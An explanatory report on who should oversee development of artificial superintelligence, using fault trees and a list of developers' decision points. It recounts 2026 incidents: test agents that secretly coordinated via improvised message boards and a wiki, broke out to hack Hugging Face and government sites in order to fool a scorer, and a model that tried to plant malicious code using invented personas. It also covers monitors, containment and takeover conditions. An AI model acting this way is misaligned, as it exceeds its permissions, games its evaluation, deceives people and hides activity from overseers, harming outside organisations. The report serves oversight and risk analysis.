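# Who should oversee the development of artificial superintelligence: governments, independent bodies, companies and researchers

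## What is being overseen, and who could oversee it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much more capable than humans across nearly all domains. It does not exist yet. A small number of companies are trying to build it, and they make most of the decisions about which systems to train, how to test them, when to start using them internally and when to sell them. Governments, parliaments, foundations and research organisations also have a stake in those decisions, and some of them have gained some access to the companies' work. People disagree about how much authority any of them should have over that work.

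### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Some definitions of superintelligence compare AI with humanity as a whole, and others with the best individual humans. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) uses the term for an AI whose intelligence vastly exceeds humanity's across a broad range of domains. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The difference could matter, because a system might outdo every individual expert and still fall short of what thousands of experts achieve together. Neither definition includes a test that an inspector could run, so forecasters tend to work with nearer milestones, such as the point at which AI can do the job of an AI researcher.

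That milestone gets so much attention because of recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI. Barrett and Baum outline it as one of two routes to superintelligence. People could create an ASI directly, or they could create a "seed" AI that builds a more intelligent AI, which builds a more intelligent one still, until the result is superintelligent. Unlike most engineered products, an improved AI can help build its successor, so each round of improvement can speed up the next. Whether this happens depends on how much of the work the AI can take over, and on things it cannot easily speed up, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

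Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own progress along this route in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

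People still chose what to work on. To test how well Claude might do this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, then compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from the best November 2025 model above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the April 2026 model's answer in 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, and an AI judged the answers, this is better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than a researcher. Anthropic said "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

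Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that in December 2025 OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

Overseers have to look at more than what people do, because people no longer carry out the whole development process (all the work of researching, training, testing, using and releasing AI systems). Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry will want to speed up that step, and the easiest way to do so is to review less.

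### Why the human process matters

Barrett and Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and wrote their chapter for a Springer volume on the technological singularity. Their web summary for lay readers dates from September 2015, years before Anthropic existed. They had no frontier developer's records to study and did not claim to. They aimed to show that risk analysts already had methods that could help people make better decisions about ASI, even with very little data.

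Barrett and Baum distinguish two ways of lowering the risk. One is to build safety into the AI itself, for instance by giving it goals that stay harmless however capable it becomes. The other is to manage the human process of research and development so that people work safely. The question of who should oversee superintelligence concerns this human process. Barrett and Baum concentrated on it because it resembles the development of other new technologies, for which tools already existed. Barrett had applied similar ideas to synthetic biology, and he and Baum, with a colleague, had analysed the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The main tool they carried over was the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce a given failure.

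In practice the two approaches rely on each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Technical research produces better methods for training and inspecting models, but somebody still has to decide to use them and accept the delay.

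The chapter's list of people who can take such decisions covers governments, non-governmental organisations active in oversight, and anyone sponsoring, conducting or otherwise supporting the research. The summary for lay readers also names philanthropic foundations and individual researchers. Barrett and Baum say that all of them have roles to play, but not who should prevail when a government and a company disagree, or what a foundation can do about a project it does not fund. The list also mixes people who do the research with people who oversee it. That is reasonable for risk management, since a researcher who drops a dangerous experiment has lowered the risk, but it is less helpful for oversight, because the overseer has to be someone other than the person doing the work.

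Barrett and Baum expected developers to need oversight even though they typically mean no harm, because accidents and unintended consequences still happen. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described one such case in a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. In July, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Rules aimed at people with bad intentions would have done little to prevent this. The useful questions are who set the limits, who was watching, and who had to be told afterwards. Onwurah asked the government about reporting requirements and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

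An incident like this also shows why Barrett and Baum wanted formal analysis instead of impressions. They cite research by Robin Dillon and colleagues, which found that people who see a narrow escape as a disaster that did not happen become less worried about the next one, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more worried. A developer and a regulator can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same incident report.

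Timing gave Barrett and Baum another reason to study the process. They describe a race to develop adequate safety measures before someone builds ASI. On this view, the risk of catastrophe is the probability that ASI comes first. Funding safety research can reduce that risk by getting the measures ready sooner, and slowing work on capabilities can reduce it by delaying ASI. Estimating the risk requires forecasting both when ASI will arrive and when safety measures will be ready. Barrett and Baum found a number of models for the first date and much less for the second.

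This description of the race is too simple, even by the standard of their own fault tree, in which an unsafe ASI causes a catastrophe only if it also gains a decisive advantage and nothing deters it. It also leaves out what happens after safety researchers finish, since a published method protects nobody if the leading developer skips it to save a month. But the basic concern still holds up. Amodei came to a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could keep up. He runs one of the companies in the race, and a general slowdown would constrain his competitors as well as him.

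### Four abilities that make up oversight

Oversight is the ability to see, judge, and change or stop work that someone else is doing. These four abilities are easier to assess separately, because an organisation can have one without the others.

To see what a developer is doing, an overseer needs access to its models, records and staff while a decision is still open. To judge the work, it needs expertise and enough independence to reach a conclusion the developer might dislike. To stop the work, it needs authority that the developer cannot simply override. Both sides must also be accountable, the developer to the overseer for what it did and the overseer to somebody else for what it let through. If nobody can question the overseer, it may grow too close to the company, or block harmless work, without anyone finding out.

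METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had considerable access to information from Anthropic but has no legal authority over it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data, documents and a private version of its risk report, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A regulator with legal powers might have acted on a finding like that, but METR could only publish it.

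Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

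In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and complaining that AI companies appeared to be putting competition ahead of public safety. The committee has a public mandate, which METR lacks, but it does not have METR's evidence, and neither body can halt a training run.

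Anthropic's reason for the redactions seems fair on its face. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would bring *A* closer for everyone. That is a much weaker reason to withhold a confidential copy from a committee of legislators, though the copy could still leak.

The British government sees more of advanced AI than its legislators do, because its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their deployment. Chris Elmore confirmed this testing for the Foreign Office on 3 December in a UK Parliament written answer, *USA: Anthropic* (2026). The MP David Reed had asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's own decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals, not yet adopted, to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. Elmore mentioned testing, close relationships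 with developers and international agreement, but did not claim that Britain had any power to halt a release or development.

### Who is building it, and how soon

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models of late 2026. Byrne's committee invited all three, together with Meta, to give evidence on AI security in October. Its possible questions, listed in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. At least one of the four has named superintelligence as its goal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the company's aim of building "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

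In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its estimate of how long this might take. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even the member of the group who expected this soonest had given only even odds of it happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and neither milestone is superintelligence.

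METR's assessment of Anthropic did most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of their earlier forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

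Their dates for the superhuman researcher depend on the method. Fitting their full model to the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of these methods rely on data from one company and outsiders cannot inspect most of the key evidence behind METR's estimate. Anthropic does say it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main result. They also want an industry-wide pause, which readers may want to bear in mind.

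Some forecasts are more cautious, including one from the same group. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the full automation of coding about three to five years later than under its previous model. In its June 2026 paper, Anthropic gives no date for recursive self-improvement and says that it is not inevitable. Progress could stall, the paper says, if more computing power and data do not produce research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off, but adds that it would give governments the most time to adapt. Under the latest of the November extrapolations, mid-2028, they would have about eighteen months.

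## Listing the decisions that create risk during development

An overseer can influence a decision only before someone makes it. Designing oversight therefore starts with listing the decision points, the steps in development at which someone can go ahead, change course or stop. One of them concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A project reaches the decision points in roughly the following order, though they overlap, because a company tests a model while still training it and its staff may use an early version well before customers can.

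| Decision point | What can go wrong | Who decides today | Does anyone outside learn of it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | People commit to building something before anyone knows how to control it, and rivals speed up in response | Founders, executives and their funders | Funders do; the public does if the company announces its aim |
| Committing computing power to a training run | The model turns out more capable than expected, or training rewards bad habits | The company's leadership | Rarely in any detail |
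| Letting AI do AI research | Staff approve work they have not understood, and its flaws pass into later models | Research managers and staff, often one task at a time | Seldom; some companies publish figures afterwards |
| Testing a model with access to live systems | Agents attack people and organisations that have no part in the test | Whoever runs the test, either the company or an outside tester | The people at risk usually do not |
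| Internal deployment | A model with access to company systems oversteps its limits, under weaker safeguards than customers get | The company | Sometimes an evaluator does, by agreement |
| Securing the weights | Someone steals them and runs the model without safeguards | The company's security team and whoever sets its budget | Seldom, because the details would help thieves |
| Publishing methods | Other developers copy an advance and skip the precautions | The researchers and their employer | Peer reviewers at most |
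| Public release | People misuse the model, or it fails in ways that no test covered | The company, though a government may ask for a delay | Often, through government testers and selected customers |
| Withdrawal | It comes too late, or copies stay in use | The company | Customers may get notice |

Outsiders get more notice of a model's public release than of the decisions that precede it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before companies release them, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July after a delay that the US government had requested, the German broadcaster DW reported. Companies make most of the earlier decisions alone, and outsiders learn of them later or never. Focusing limited attention on release misses the dangers that models can pose before customers use them.

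Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company that halts a training run loses time and money but can start again. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen or offered for download, or withdraw a method once it has been published. Withdrawal therefore works best while a model is still inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the research model mainly responsible because no customer had a copy, and it did so.

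### When a test reaches live systems

The Hugging Face incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to test how capable several of its models were. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to work together and get online. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

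When agents could not solve a problem honestly, they looked for a way to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the incident at OpenAI's request. They told the magazine Fortune that the agents could already produce the right answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

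OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared software service, the security team opened an incident. It rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
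- By 8 July the agents had built another board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators connected the attack to the company's own agents on 20 July, a week after it had peaked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The harm came from the decision to test a model on hacking in an environment with a route to live systems. OpenAI had let the agents install software through a service that could reach the internet, though it had not knowingly given them internet access. But the trouble started at an earlier decision point. An agent left the first message during a training run on 12 May, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended means. An overseer who inspected only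 the final test would have missed how the agents learned to behave this way.

The decision to restart, between 5 and 8 July, seems the most useful one for an overseer to have known about. By then OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised internet access, an alert and an outage, though no single group of staff had connected them. Staff probably saw restarting as the end of a repair rather than a new decision about risk. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it.

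OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A better alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had been more ready to stop the test than their colleagues were in June.

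Federal review before release would not have covered the research model that mainly caused the incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, was also involved, but to a lesser extent.

### Choosing access, and getting it by mistake

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given its agents internet access. It wanted to measure what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

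In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It reacted much faster than OpenAI once an alarm went off, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. Outsiders learned of it on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

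This incident falls under the decision to test with access to live systems, and a public body made that decision. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement soon enough as the models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time rather than allowing it by default. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident, which was sensible because an overseer that runs dangerous tests needs somebody to check its work too.

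These results may not fully apply to ordinary use, because AISI ran the models in a form that no customer can buy, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt explains only part of the overstepping.

At Anthropic, models were given internet access by mistake and did not have to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described three cases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The company later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's assessment, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration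 error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it found, and identified no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

OpenAI has reported a similar configuration error in an outside evaluator's tests of its models. An overseer who asks a developer only whether it gave a model internet access could therefore get an honest "no" even when an error lets the model reach the internet and attack somebody. The overseer would learn more by asking what stops the model from reaching the internet, who last checked that barrier, and who would notice if it failed.

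### Deciding what counts as an incident

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found that the agents had not used the regulator's credentials, accessed non-public information or changed the regulator's systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press story. The activity came to light in a continuing review of how OpenAI's agents used the internet during training and evaluation, so it belongs to two decision points, training runs and tests with access to live systems.

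Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research, and reading a public web page is harmless. But Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found misbehaviour on other federal and state websites, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. It used data from the open web and reported some of its findings to OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore sometimes detect this kind of activity without access to the company, but only after the agents leave public traces.

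Earlier the same month, Fortune had reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, a longer delay than in the Hugging Face case. It had handled that case as a security incident, using an established procedure, but saw the wiki activity as another example of a kind of misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend) that it had already documented. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the company said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

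How staff classify an incident is therefore also a decision point, although it comes after the event. Outsiders may hear within days about something staff call a security breach, but may never hear about something they call a known quirk of the model, even when it is the same behaviour that led to the breach. The wiki and the improvised board inside OpenAI served the same purpose.

### Internal deployment as a source of risk

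Internal deployment is a company's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. It carries particular risks because staff may give the model access to code, computing power and internal systems that no customer could offer, and because the model may run with fewer safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the ExploitGym problems. The figure comes from one set of unusually provocative tasks, so it is weak evidence about everyday office work, but it shows that the version inside a company can be much more dangerous than the version on sale, even when the weights are identical.

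A short check before internal use will not catch everything. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it gave staff wider use of agents running Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. It points out that reviewers had too little time to test long-running tasks. It would prefer companies to widen access in stages, monitor the model as it works and renew permission at intervals.

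There is a reasonable case for internal use as a precaution. Anthropic discovered the behaviour because its own staff were using the model under observation, and it is better to find such problems before customers do. This defence depends on the company watching closely and being willing to withdraw the model. OpenAI once paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards, and it told the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, praised both decisions but complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and do only enough about it to allow the next deployment.

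Outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own account of how closely it monitors internal use of its models. Evaluators who work inside a developer may see some of this use, but only on terms the developer accepts. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had to ask for basic information that an overseer would need: how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The office also noted that OpenAI's previous reply had named no government agency with which it had shared information.

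### What automated research does to human decision points

Automated AI research changes the list in a different way, by reducing the number of choices that a person makes or reviews. When an engineer writes code by hand, somebody has looked at every change and had a chance to reconsider it. Those moments work as safeguards, although nobody designed them to. An agent that receives a goal and returns finished work makes dozens of choices along the way, while its supervisor decides only whether to accept the result.

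Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Roughly one change in eight therefore went through without that kind of human help. The 88% is evidence that people remain involved, but it covers anything from rewriting the code to giving the agent a hint, and it doesn't measure the volume of changes. If the number of changes doubles and the share stays the same, the same staff working the same hours will have half as much time for each change that needs them. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer has far more than doubled, so the time for each change would fall even further.

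OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents at more stages of their work and gave them longer and more complex tasks, though the agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

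Many of these interventions presumably happened because the agent was stuck. They gave a person a reason to look at the work, but as agents improve, interventions will become rarer and people will look at the work less often. The DeepMind figure has the same weakness, since it measures how often the AI still needs people. A company that wants people to keep making certain decisions will have to reserve those decisions on purpose and accept that this slows the work down.

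People cannot make all of these decisions themselves. Forlini reported that METR and Redwood Research counted about 70,000 messages from 1,200 agents on the board at the centre of the Hugging Face incident. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them. The worst of the attack took three days. OpenAI is therefore working towards monitors that can shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Automating the decision to stop is probably right when agents move this fast. People would still have to set an agent's permissions before it starts, choose what triggers a shutdown, and decide whether the work may resume. These decisions are few enough for an outsider to follow, and slow enough that someone could object before the company makes them.

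## Drawing the paths to catastrophe as a fault tree

Engineers draw a fault tree to work out which mistakes have to coincide before a catastrophe happens. A list of decision points shows only where people can make a dangerous mistake. An overseer with a small staff needs to know which mistakes have to coincide, because if one bad decision is enough, somebody has to watch every decision, but if several have to go wrong together, making just one of them reliable could prevent the catastrophe.

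### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the outcome people want to avoid, called the top event, and works back to its causes. Logic gates connect the causes to the events above them. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

A small example is a fault tree for the testing incidents of 2026, with "a test agent attacks an outside organisation" as the top event. An AND gate connects it to three causes: the agent tries to attack, it has a route to the internet, and nobody stops it in time. The route to the internet has an OR gate beneath it, because agents can get online in several ways. AISI gave its agents access on purpose, a configuration error gave it to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents found their own way online. Closing one route leaves the other two open, but stopping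 agents in time would work whichever route they took.

To calculate the probability of an AND gate, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of its events, using for each the chance that it happens given that the events already counted have happened. For an OR gate, the analyst subtracts the chance that none of the events happens from one. If each of the three routes has a 10% chance of being open, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

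An event tree runs forwards, starting with something going wrong and branching wherever a safeguard or a person might succeed or fail. For example, once an agent is online, a monitor may or may not raise an alert, and if it does, staff may or may not stop the test. At OpenAI on 27 June, the monitor raised an alert but staff let the test continue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale, in a 1975 study of reactor safety, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

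In their chapter, Barrett and Baum use event trees to represent uncertainty and timing. One has two branches, for whether superintelligence is possible. Another has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which someone might make the decisive intellectual breakthrough. An ordinary fault tree has no dates, so an overseer who wants to know when safeguards must be ready also needs something like the yearly event tree.

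### Six conditions for catastrophe

The chapter includes a simple fault tree for superintelligence. Barrett and Baum drew a much more detailed one, called ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). Its top event is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction. In the model's scenario, a seed AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause the catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen.

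| Condition | Why it might not hold | Interventions in the model | Invented probability, for the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Physics or human ability may rule it out | None | 0.9 |
| Someone builds a self-improving AI | Projects fail, or somebody stops them | Review boards | 0.8 |
| Containment fails | The AI stops improving, or never gains enough power | Review boards, enhancing humans, confinement, enforcement by other AIs | 0.5 |
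| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | A method works and the developer uses it properly | Encouraging safety research | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may turn out to be cooperative | None | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it | Someone convinces it that causing harm is against its interests | None | 0.95 |

Scholars disagreed about several of these conditions. Some suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become altruistic for game-theoretic reasons. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, since even an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. This is almost true by definition, so the last condition probably adds little protection.

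None of the six conditions requires a company to release the AI. A superintelligence could meet all of them while only its developer was using it.

The model includes several routes to a seed AI. Developers might build one with roughly human-level general intelligence, or copy some or all of the workings of a human brain. They might also build a specialist that is below human level in most respects but unusually good at coding and AI research. This last route most resembles the automated AI research that companies are now pursuing. It also means that weakness at other tasks would be poor evidence that an AI could not serve as a seed AI.

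Containment has two parts. Limits on takeoff, the period of rapid self-improvement, can stop an AI from becoming superintelligent. If they fail, other measures might still prevent the superintelligence from gaining decisive power. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either part fails, which would be an OR gate, but then explain that the AI has to become superintelligent and also escape containment, which would be an AND gate. Only the AND gate fits their definition of containment. If each part independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate.

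The most detailed branch covers human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. People might rely on mathematical proof before launch, shape the AI's goals through reward and punishment as it improves, or try something else. Each kind of attempt can fail because nobody makes it, the theory is wrong, people carry it out badly, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can come before or during takeoff, which makes 30 entries (3 × 5 × 2). An overseer can check whether a developer made an attempt and followed its own method. It is much harder to check whether the theory behind the method is right, because the developer may not know either.

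### Decision nodes and uncertain gates

ASI-PATH also uses elements of influence diagrams, another standard tool for showing choices as well as chance events. A decision node stands for something people can choose to do, and an arrow from it shows which probability the choice would change.

Barrett and Baum include five such choices. Review boards, which would assess projects and could block dangerous ones, affect whether anyone builds each type of seed AI and whether a developer uses containment at all. Enhancing human abilities, such as with brain-computer interfaces, helps only in a slow takeoff, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. Restricting the AI through its own hardware or software (confinement) makes escape less likely, as does using other AIs to police it. Safety research affects all 30 entries in the branch on goals.

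A choice can have several arrows because it may work better in some places than in others. Barrett and Baum suggest that a review board might do more about a large dedicated project than about an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. They offer the arrows as illustrations and say other interventions could act elsewhere in the tree. Anyone proposing a new oversight rule can usefully try to draw its arrow. If the rule makes no condition less likely, it does not reduce the risk of this catastrophe, though it may do some other good.

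In one version of the branch on goals, Barrett and Baum labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know which logic to use. One of these gates covers four things developers might build into a seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and any other measure. If any one of these would be enough, the gate is an AND gate, because all four must fail before safety is lost. For example, an AI that stays open to correction might not need safe goals at launch, since people could adjust them later. But the AI might need all four, since safe goals are useless if they change later. A single failure would then be enough to lose safety, which makes it an OR gate.

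Suppose each of the four measures independently has a 30% chance of failing. The chance of overall failure is 0.8% with the AND gate (0.3⁴) and 76% with the OR gate (1 − 0.7⁴). Finding out which gate is right would matter more than any plausible improvement in the 30% estimate. Barrett and Baum propose running the model with each combination of gates and perhaps giving each combination a probability. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but it would be better to show a decision maker both results than to average them, because neither view of the problem supports the average of 38%.

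### A worked example

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities into ASI-PATH, because many of the values were highly uncertain. The numbers in the table are invented and show only how the arithmetic works. Each is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold. Multiplying them gives the probability of catastrophe:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.092, or 9.2%.

If better containment cuts its chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.4, the total falls to 7.4%. An equal proportional cut in the chance that human attempts at safe goals fail, from 0.3 to 0.24, would also give 7.4%. The structure of the tree therefore does not favour one over the other. With a single AND gate, effort should go wherever it achieves the largest proportional reduction.

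This holds only if the conditions do not affect one another. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy put numbers into the model and found that the best strength of confinement depended on other parts of the model.

Long chains of AND conditions can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Six conditions with a probability of 90% each give a combined probability of 53%. If an analyst splits each condition in two and gives all twelve a probability of 90%, the result drops to 28%, even though the actual risk is the same. Each part of a split condition should usually get a higher probability than the original condition had, and an overseer who receives a low result should check that the analyst made this adjustment.

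### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication is right only if each probability is estimated given the conditions above it. An assessor might instead estimate how often containment fails across all developers, then how often attempts at safe goals fail, and multiply the two averages. The result can be far too low if the same developers tend to fail at both.

Suppose half of the developers who might build a seed AI are hasty and half are careful, and all the other numbers stay the same.

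| Developer | Containment fails | Attempts at safe goals fail | Both fail | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 24.6% |
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.2% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 12.9% |

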